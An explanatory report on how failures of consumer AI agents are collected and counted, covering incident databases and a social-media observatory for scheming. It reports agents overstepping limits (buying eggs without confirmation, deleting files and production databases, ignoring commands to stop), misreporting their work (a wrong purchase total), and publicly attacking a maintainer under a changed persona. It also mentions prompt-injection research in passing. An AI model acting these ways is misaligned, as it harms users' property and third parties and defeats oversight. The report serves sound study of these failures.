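# Learning from the everyday failures of consumer AI agents through incident reporting

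## What an everyday agent failure is and why people collect them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by using tools to run commands, browse websites, pay for things or send messages. Several companies have offered agents to the general public since 2025, and these agents sometimes delete the wrong files, buy things nobody ordered or send emails nobody approved. Incident reporting means collecting accounts of such failures so that people other than the victim can learn from them. Aviation, medicine and heavy industry have long had formal reporting systems, but the practice is only a few years old for AI agents.

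### A dozen eggs

OpenAI released Operator, one of the first consumer agents, in the United States on 23 January 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator had its own browser, where it read web pages from screenshots and operated them with a cursor and keyboard. About two weeks later, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler was trying it on his own errands, and he described the results in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025).

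Fowler told Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order, and Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him on his phone that he had just bought something on Instacart.

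The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the first price. Delivery at $7.99, service fees of $4, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag brought the bill to $31.43. Operator bought the eggs without asking him, then listed the purchase in its window with a wrong total of $19.68.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's safety tests at release, says that Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In a test on 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. Fowler's egg purchase looks like the same kind of failure as the remaining 8%. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Operator may have taken his remark about adding eggs as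 permission to fill a basket and check out, but the published facts don't show whether the remark played any part.

Operator made another error during the same tests, but it cost Fowler nothing. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. Since he was paying $68, he checked the browser window himself and saw that the plan was $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. He asked for the full price, got the right figure, and also learned that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

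The misread plan is the sort of mistake a chatbot makes. A wrong answer does no damage until a person acts on it, so the person has a chance to check it first. But Fowler could not judge the decision to buy the eggs until his card had been charged. After reviewing 695 documented incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that what people can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between the points where it involves them. The same model on the same task can thus fail harmlessly in one set-up and do damage in another. A confirmation prompt turns the action back into a proposal, so a missing prompt matters more than a poor choice of eggs.

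Operator no longer exists as a separate product, since OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT in July 2025. The problem has outlived it. In November 2026 the personal-finance publisher Kiplinger was still advising readers on unwanted orders, in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by whether harm actually happened. An *incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts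 as harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum amount.

A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This broad category includes a saved credit card that an agent can use without asking, even when the agent buys nothing. A *near miss* is a narrower category, in which something did go wrong and could have caused harm, but luck or a person's intervention prevented it. If Fowler had stayed at his desk and closed the window at the checkout page, his story would be a near miss. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Others count them as incidents, including the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports whose definition of an incident covers "near harm" events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found this disagreement throughout the field. As a result, two collections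 can differ in size simply because only one includes near misses.

Two further terms separate everyday failures from the security research that fills much of the public record. *Realized harm* is harm that a real party suffered. In 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented a customer who lost any. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, therefore codes that case as a demonstrated weakness with no realized harm. A *no-adversary failure* is one in which the agent went wrong on an ordinary task without an attacker triggering it. The registry contains 92 of these. The egg purchase fits both terms, because Fowler paid for the eggs and nobody had tricked Operator into buying them.

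### Where "consumer" begins and ends

A consumer agent is one that an individual runs for their own ends, with their own account, files, money and name at stake. A customer-service bot is not a consumer agent, because a company chose it and set its limits. Neither is an agent that an employer gives to its staff. Account type is a useful but rough way to tell the difference. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, use it to separate individual from organisational users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But a freelancer may do paid work through a personal account, and a founder who runs an agent on the company's database is acting both as an individual and for a business.

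Coding agents count as consumer agents when they run on someone's own computer, partly because their users now include people who aren't developers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers such as analysts and researchers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Among individual users, the number of non-developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), though the company did not give the starting number. These people ask for reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which the agent produces by writing and running code that can also delete their files. In November 2026, a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking an agent to renumber some pages,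 as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026).

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told Fortune (2026) that coding agents could reach "billions of users" if OpenAI managed to sandbox them properly. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. Proper sandboxing matters a great deal to someone with no IT department and, quite possibly, no backup.

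### Ten reports out of how many?

Suppose the maker of an agent receives ten reports of deleted files in a month. If people gave the agent a thousand tasks that month, at least one task in a hundred ended in lost files, and the maker should probably withdraw the product. If people gave it a billion tasks, the reported rate is one in a hundred million. The number of tasks is the *denominator*, and without it a count of failures is almost useless for judging how reliable the agent is.

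The second figure is also only a floor, because most victims may never write in. If one in a thousand does, the ten reports stand for 10,000 deletions, or one task in 100,000. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three quantities that a raw count mixes together. In the case of agents, the relation is:

reports = tasks × share of tasks that fail × share of failures that someone reports

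A rise in reports can come from any of the three. Codex's weekly users grew more than sixfold between February and June 2026. If the agent, the amount each person used it and people's readiness to complain had all stayed the same, reports would have grown just as much, and anyone watching only the count would have concluded that Codex was getting worse. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

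Counting users is a poor way to estimate the number of tasks, though. By June, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of daily use were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread across several agents at once. Tasks also vary in length. OpenAI estimated that, by May, a quarter of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person over eight hours. An agent has many more chances to go wrong in a job that long than in a search for eggs.

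Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question before counting anything, by specifying the population, what it was exposed to, which events to count and over what period. For Fowler's case, the question might be how many of the shopping tasks that Americans gave Operator in February 2025 it paid for without the user's approval. OpenAI could perhaps have worked that out from its own records, but outsiders could not. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, the usage data either do not exist or are not public. *The Agent Incident Registry* has no denominators, so Kumar and colleagues decline to derive failure rates from it.

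*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents, is one of the few attempts to fill the gap. It compares an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. This is weak evidence that failures are becoming rarer relative to use, because the incident index combines harms with near misses and blocked attempts at misuse, and covers AI far beyond consumer agents. Usage would also outpace reported incidents if people stopped reporting failures that no longer surprised them.

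OpenAI's 92% is a true rate, based on 607 tasks, but OpenAI picked the tasks, and the tasks in a test may not resemble real use. Counts of real-life failures have the opposite weakness, since they lack a denominator. Much of the work of learning from agent failures is getting from one kind of evidence to the other.

### From a failure to a test

That work has several steps. Someone notices a failure and reports it, an editor or a company records it, investigators look for the cause, and the developer decides whether to act. An evaluation (a repeatable test of how often a model behaves in a given way) then checks later models for the same fault. The egg purchase shows most of these steps and how easily a case can fail to get from one to the next.

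Fowler noticed the purchase because his card app sent an alert. Operator's own summary gave the wrong price. Automated monitoring by the company cannot fully replace an alert user. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The report of Fowler's case was an article in a national newspaper, which few users could arrange. The record is *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a short description with a single news report attached.

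Investigation is the hardest step to see from outside. Fowler could reconstruct only part of what had happened. A full account would require the transcript of what he asked and what Operator said and did, as well as the activity log of its commands, tool calls and results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports usually omit such material because it is sensitive. OpenAI did tell Fowler that it had chosen to impose stricter confirmation requirements and get better at detecting ambiguous requests.

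In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator and ran its confirmation test again. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that called for it, and in every financial transaction in the test set. The improvement may not have been a response to the egg purchase, since the test predates it and the addendum does not mention Fowler. A perfect score on a fixed set of transactions also doesn't show how often the agent will fail to ask when people use it to shop.

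### Three uses for a report

The most immediate reason to collect reports is to repair the product. One report can be enough if it has the detail an engineer needs, even if the failure rate is unknown. The repair doesn't have to involve changing the model. For example, a shop could ask for the card's security code again, or the agent could lose access to saved cards.

Developers can also turn reports into tests for later models. Before release, they can test for the failures they have thought of, but users then do things that nobody thought of. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations set up explicit routines for updating evaluations with what they observe in the field. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case contains an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could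 therefore pass them all and still make a mistake like the egg purchase, which involved no attacker. To be useful as a test, a report has to describe the task in enough detail for someone to recreate it.

The third use is early warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that adverse event reporting, the kind of system that medical regulators run, picks up unexpected risks in time for early action. Fowler raised a similar concern after the egg purchase, wondering what would happen once an agent had access to his work email, thermostat or car. It is hard to know whether small failures predict large ones, and a single purchase cannot settle the question. Identifying trends requires data on how often agents are used as well as how often they fail. A warning system also needs reports of near misses, so that people can learn from them before harm occurs. Near misses are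 scarce in the public record. Of the 92 failures without an adversary that Kumar and colleagues collected, 87 had already caused harm.

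## How public incident databases record agent failures

Five public databases include reports of AI agent failures. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository cover AI harm of every kind, from deepfake fraud to robotaxi crashes, and all three predate consumer agents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records and gathers no reports of its own. The Agent Incident Registry is the only one limited to agents.

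On 17 June 2026, Wang and colleagues found 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in the AIAAIC repository. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the OECD's monitor added about 330 records a month in 2025. The databases' sizes are hard to compare because each database counts something different as a record.

| Database | Run by | Source of its records | What one record is | Size |
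|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public documents that users submit or editors find | One event, with every report about it | 1,505 (June 2026) |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | News articles that language models sort | A group of similar news events | About 330 new records a month (2025) |
| AIAAIC repository | AIAAIC, an independent project | Public sources that its team curates by hand | An incident or a controversy | 2,249 (June 2026) |
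| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | The AI Incident Database | One of that database's incidents, with new labels | 1,600 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Enkrypt AI, a company | Advisories, security research, press, courts and other databases | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 (September 2026) |

### How a complaint became Incident 1719

The AI Incident Database takes its basic idea from CVE, the catalogue that gives each publicly known software vulnerability a permanent number. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By November 2026 its incident numbers had passed 1,840, although it probably has slightly fewer live records because editors retire duplicates.

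Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a news article, court filing, company statement or social media post. If the event is already in the database, the link is added to that incident as another *report*. If not, an editor creates a new *incident ID*. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and an identifiable AI system, without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The harm has to go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source has to support the essential facts. Editors check the entry against its source but don't investigate whether the source is right, which is why many titles contain the word "reportedly".

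Under the guide, a near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a nearby worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but they usually don't record one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. By the same reasoning, if an agent's own confirmation prompt stops a deletion, that normally isn't an incident. The database therefore contains little evidence of how often such safeguards work.

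Incident 1719 in the AI Incident Database is a fairly typical agent entry. Its summary appears on the database's *AI agent system users* page, which lists cases by the kind of person involved. A Reddit user had authorised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair isolated copies of software for analysing historical stock-options data. On 19 September 2026, a sub-agent that the main agent had given part of the job allegedly went outside the copies and into the live project, where it deleted about 48,218 files and the project's version history in 103 seconds. The entry has one report attached, and its summary ends with a warning that nobody has independently verified the account.

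That summary gives the product, the date, the scale and roughly what went wrong. It omits which Claude model was running, which permissions the user had granted, whether there was a backup, whether the files were recovered and whether Anthropic replied. Some of these details are missing for lack of space, since the guide recommends descriptions of about 500 characters. But the form also has no field for permissions, commands or recovery, so those facts appear only if the source contains them and an editor chooses to mention them.

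In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general computer tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, and it allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos. According to the description, Apple's support staff helped him recover them. Because that detail is recorded only in free text, researchers can't filter for cases in which people got their files back. Wang and colleagues also had trouble coding how much freedom each agent had, because reports rarely described approval requirements, background operation or the scope of an agent's actions. They settled for two broad levels of autonomy, low and high.

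Tags can also mislead. Incident 1719 is tagged "Enterprise AI systems", although its summary mentions no employer and the guide reserves that tag for AI in an organisational or production workflow. A researcher who excluded enterprise cases to study consumers would miss this incident.

The number of reports attached to an entry also doesn't reliably show how well supported it is. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer connected Claude Code to the live database of a personal project in July 2026, and the agent wiped all 22 tables. The entry has three reports, but one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two are web articles that appear to retell it. One of the articles puts the event in early August, while the entry is dated 28 July. The page's automatic list of similar incidents includes a copyright dispute and two car crashes but omits Incident 1672, in which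 another coding agent had emptied a software engineer's production database two weeks earlier.

### One news story, three hundred failures

The OECD's monitor replaces editors with language models. Event Registry, a news-tracking platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains what came next as of September 2025:

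1. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discarded groups that seemed unrelated to AI harm. The larger GPT-4o then labelled the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models labelled each article in a group separately. If most articles disagreed with the group's label, the group took theirs.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote a title and summary from three articles, which the monitor selected by the ranking of their outlets. It also filled in the country, the type and severity of harm and the people affected.
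4. The same model compared the new entry with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merged those that belonged together.

The OECD does not verify the articles. Its methodology page gives inconsistent counts of the resulting entries, with about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's figure of 330 a month fits the lower count.

This method can record hundreds of failures as one incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry dated 29 August 2026, covers a news story about the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that collects agent failures from social media. The observatory had counted more than 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or did harm, nearly double the number for June. The monitor lists them all as a single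 incident, which would count the same in a monthly chart as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry about a failure at one company. If each of the 300 cases had its own entry, together they would nearly match the number of entries the monitor usually adds in a month.

The OECD's definition of an incident includes "a series of events", so a model that applies it literally can correctly file a story about a month of failures as one incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, aggregate findings are "issues" unless someone can resolve them into identifiable events, so the same story would add nothing to the AI Incident Database's count of incidents. The failures of July 2026 can therefore be counted as 300, one or zero, depending on the source.

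Merging also makes the descriptive fields less informative. The entry lists the types of harm as "public interest" and "psychological", and those affected as consumers and the general public. These labels cannot describe 300 different cases, and nobody could use them to identify a particular agent or task.

The monitor can also split one event in two. It attaches new articles to an event for four days, and according to its methodology, later coverage will probably show up as a separate event. Coverage of a developer's explanation two weeks after a deletion could therefore appear as a second event.

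Machine-written summaries tend to be worded more confidently than an editor's. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, lost his site's database in early 2026 when Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* qualifies the deletion with "reportedly". The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states the deletion as fact and attributes it to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". That explanation may well be right, but a language model inferred it from press coverage.

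### How far the collections overlap

AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, is the largest of the hand-curated databases, partly because it includes controversies as well as incidents. A 2022 comparison, *Why We Need to Know More*, found that its entries gave only the year of an event, whereas the AI Incident Database gave start and end dates. AIAAIC does have a field for the name of the AI system, and Wang and colleagues identified 98 agent products by checking more than 400 product names from that field by hand.

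They also compared the two databases by taking every title that contained the word "agent". AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16. Of the 30 different incidents, only six (20%) appeared in both. The sample is tiny, and it may understate the overlap, since one editor may put "agent" in a title where another names only the product. Still, anyone who searched just one of the databases would probably miss a good part of the public record.

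The overlap between the two databases is not a reliable basis for estimating how many incidents both missed. Ecologists estimate a fish population from the share of tagged fish in a second catch, and the same formula gives a total of 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents. But the formula assumes that the two samples are independent, and both sets of editors read the same news, so a famous case is likely to end up in both databases and an obscure one in neither. Kumar and colleagues note a similar problem: they cannot use the duplicates among their own sources to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

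Agent failures are hard to find even in incident databases. Wang and colleagues searched by product name, tag and title, then checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 more agent failures. If the sample is representative, the remaining records contain about 230 more, compared with the 695 in their study.

The MIT tracker makes incidents easier to sort but doesn't add new ones, so counting it as another source would count the same incidents twice. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language-model system from Arcola AI reads the reports behind each incident and labels the severity of the harm, its cause, the type of risk and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The incident involving the Davidov family's photos is labelled "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness". These labels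 are reasonable, but all four would also fit a chatbot's arithmetic error.

The quality of the labels is still uncertain. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so a ranking of incidents by severity depends on a judgement about which careful readers often differ. Several models matched the reviewers' consensus about as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on everything after the team rewrote its instructions, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them.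 The team plans a larger study with separate cases.

### A registry only for agents

The Agent Incident Registry (2026) aims to catalogue agent failures the way CVE catalogues software vulnerabilities. Each record has a permanent number, a source that the curators retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. Anyone can propose a case by submitting a primary source and a one-sentence description of what the agent did.

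Kumar and colleagues built the first version of their database by searching 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, the press and court records. This gave them 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs that shared an identifier, source, quotation or date, or had similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a source and excluded them from every statistic.

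A single curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review caught errors but did not measure whether two people would independently choose the same labels. As in the AI Incident Database, a source shows only that someone made a claim, and the curators did not reproduce the failures.

The registry's most useful feature is that it codes how an event became public separately from whether anyone suffered harm. The two turn out to be closely related:

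| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in real life | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Most entries in the registry describe things that researchers showed an agent could do, and hardly any of those harmed anyone. Near misses are rare among the failures that involved no adversary, presumably because people seldom publicise a failure that did them no harm.

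For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues kept only records in which a generative AI system had itself taken the action. This excluded, for example, self-driving cars and cases where a person acted on a chatbot's bad advice. Of the remaining 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. They then tested how much this share depended on a few prolific publishers. One security research site, embracethered.com, accounted for 75 of the records, none of which involved realized harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% (67 of 166 records) without the ten largest sources.

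Both percentages are shares of published records rather than of agent tasks, so neither is a failure rate. According to the registry's website, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." If security researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the share with realized harm would fall from 24% to 19%, although no agent had become safer. The 40% doesn't correct this problem, because dropping the largest sources only produces a different selection of published records.

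The same problem can create a convincing but false pattern. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants that act only at a user's request, but in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from security disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still raise the risk of harm, but these records aren't enough to determine whether it does.

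Even a database designed for agents can't record what its sources leave out. Every record in the registry is coded for whether a safeguard existed and held, according to its website, but the paper reports that the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether it held. The agent's level of access to tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487, so we can't tell from the registry whether narrower permissions would have prevented any of the damage.

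Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. This could affect which cases they collect and how they code them, since the company benefits if agents look dangerous, especially if they look vulnerable to attack. They separate demonstrated from realized harm, which works against that interest because hundreds of laboratory attacks aren't counted as damage. They also provide their data and every merge decision for others to check. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data in September 2026.

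### Whose failures get in

The general databases contain few agent failures. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 109 incident IDs added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026 and classified seven of them, about 6%, as failures of agents or workflow software. The largest group was 22 scams that used deepfakes and other synthetic media. The roundup put a few more agent cases under cybersecurity because they involved deliberate abuse.

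Only two of the seven incidents clearly concern an individual's own files. One is the deletion of the Davidov family's photos. In the other, Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. The other five involve company databases, a cloud service and open-source projects.

The 6% depends heavily on where the editors looked. During those months Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed, and he found many scams there. If he had searched forums for coding agents instead, the proportions would surely have been different.

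His search also shows that incidents can be recorded long after they happen. Several of the scams dated from 2024, and one from 2023. Charts by date of incident therefore keep changing for years, and they nearly always show too few incidents in the most recent months. The OECD's monitor is much faster, processing events within one to four days, but it depends on journalists having noticed them. For this reason, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the monitor's data, tracks shares of media coverage rather than the frequency of harm.

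Reliance on the news favours victims whom journalists already follow. In July 2026 an agent deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor. The AI Incident Database has four reports on that incident, but only one on the Reddit user who lost 48,000 files. Other victims in the database's agent cases include a venture capitalist and a director of AI alignment at Meta. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented. However, their guide allows a first-hand social media post as the basis for an entry when no other direct evidence exists, so unknown users' cases can also be recorded. The OECD's monitor draws only on news outlets, so it misses any complaint that no journalist picks up.

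## Finding failures in social media posts

People whose agents misbehave often post a screenshot on social media, and most of these posts never reach a journalist or a database editor. The Loss of Control Observatory searches for these posts directly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked and what it found on X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

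The observatory looks for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. It also collects "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be covert or unintended but need not be both. Many everyday failures fit this wider category, such as an agent deleting files after its user told it not to.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The method starts with a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting either scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search used more than 1,000 terms, including "delete", "without permission", "yikes" and the skull emoji. The researchers required an image or link because they wanted transcripts. A screenshot of a coding agent's window can show the command it ran, rather than only what the user believes happened.

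A fast, cheap language model then rated each post for signs of scheming. It was instructed to rate doubtful posts higher, because posts discarded at this stage were not examined further. This step still removed 94.6% of the posts.

Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read the remaining posts and the text in their images, and scored each from 0 to 9. The score combined how much the behaviour looked like scheming with how good the evidence was. A post without a transcript was supposed to get 0, however dramatic the story. A 3 meant that an ordinary mistake was at least as likely as scheming. A 5 required a transcript or screenshot that made scheming more plausible than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible reports.

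| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Reports that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Credible reports (5 or more out of 9) | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The last step merged posts about the same event. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least slightly similar. Merging had the largest effect on a case from February 2026, which accounted for 112 of the 895 credible reports. In that case, an agent cleared hundreds of emails out of the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop.

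The software also merged unrelated events. It treated six deletions by Claude as one incident, although six different users had lost things such as an app's directory, a database and a Downloads folder. A review of every group with three or more posts caught this error, but it also split five posts about the coding platform Replit into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, one of these posts was a round-up of failures by several agents, and two were later reports of events that the other two had already covered. The five posts therefore probably describe two incidents. One of the two, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in July 2025, before the collection period began. Three extra incidents hardly matter in a total of 698, but the example shows that incidents were counted by the date of the post, not the date of the failure.

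### Checking the scores

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts, and nine language models scored the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, a statistic that takes into account how far apart two scores are. Each disagreement incurs a penalty equal to the square of the gap, so a four-point gap costs sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The total is then compared with the penalty that would result if both raters kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to posts at random:

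weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

The two reviewers scored 0.70, meaning their penalty was 30% of the chance level. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the models, 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus.

This doesn't make the model a better judge than the reviewers. The consensus was usually the average of their two scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores because averaging smooths out individual differences. The researchers also chose the model from nine candidates because it did best on these same 52 posts, so part of its lead may be luck.

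A bigger worry is that credible reports are so rare. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, but only 895 of the 183,420 reports, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 posts that deserved less, about 460 of the 895 would be errors, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to reveal such a rare error. It would be more informative to have people score a random sample of the 895 without seeing the model's scores.

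The number of incidents also depends on the score threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a threshold of 6, the total would have been 182.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The incident that scored 8 began in February 2026, when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". According to some of the posts on X, the agent also resubmitted its code under a different persona. Shambaugh gave his own account on his blog.

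The owner later published the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it received with every task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the prompt was not explicitly designed to cause such behaviour. This makes it less likely that the owner deliberately ordered the attack, although the evidence comes from the person with the most reason to deny it. The case is otherwise unusually well supported, because the victim is named and the attack was public.

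Because the attack was public, it also doesn't clearly meet the paper's definition of scheming, which requires concealment. The paper lists the case under "strategic misalignment", meaning several steps towards a goal that the user or developer did not intend. The strongest case in the collection is therefore an example of scheming-related behaviour.

### What a fivefold rise can mean

The paper's most widely repeated finding is that incidents rose 4.9-fold. The observatory found 65 in the first 32 days of the period and 319 in the last 32, an increase from about two a day to ten. A rise this large is very unlikely to be a random fluctuation. But as with any raw count, it could come from more tasks or readier reporting as well as from worse agents. For posts on X, reporting has two parts, because someone has to notice the failure and then choose to post about it:

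incidents found = tasks × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they post it

Suppose that over those months people gave agents twice as many tasks, became 1.5 times as likely to notice a failure, and became 1.6 times as likely to post about one they noticed. The count would rise 4.8-fold (2 × 1.5 × 1.6) even if the failure rate stayed the same. If the number of tasks had quadrupled instead, the same rise would mean that agents failed half as often. If tasks had doubled but people were no more likely to notice or post about failures, the failure rate would have to have risen about 2.5-fold. These numbers are invented, but the observatory's data don't rule out any of the three cases.

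The first factor probably grew a lot. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so people gave it few or no tasks during the first 32 days, yet it was involved in both the matplotlib attack and the loss of Yue's emails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also released new coding models over the same months. Both OpenClaw stories spread on X during the final 32 days, which may have prompted other users to check what their own agents had done and post about it.

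Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and compared the rise in incidents with two baselines from X. Reports that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The upward trend in incidents remained when the researchers controlled for the daily volume of both kinds of post in a statistical model.

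The baselines are a good answer to the suggestion that people were simply complaining more about AI in general, but they don't rule out the other factors. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold rise to explain, and in the invented example, the growth in tasks and in noticing failures is enough to account for it (2 × 1.5 = 3). A baseline made of posts doesn't measure how many tasks people gave their agents or how many failures they missed.

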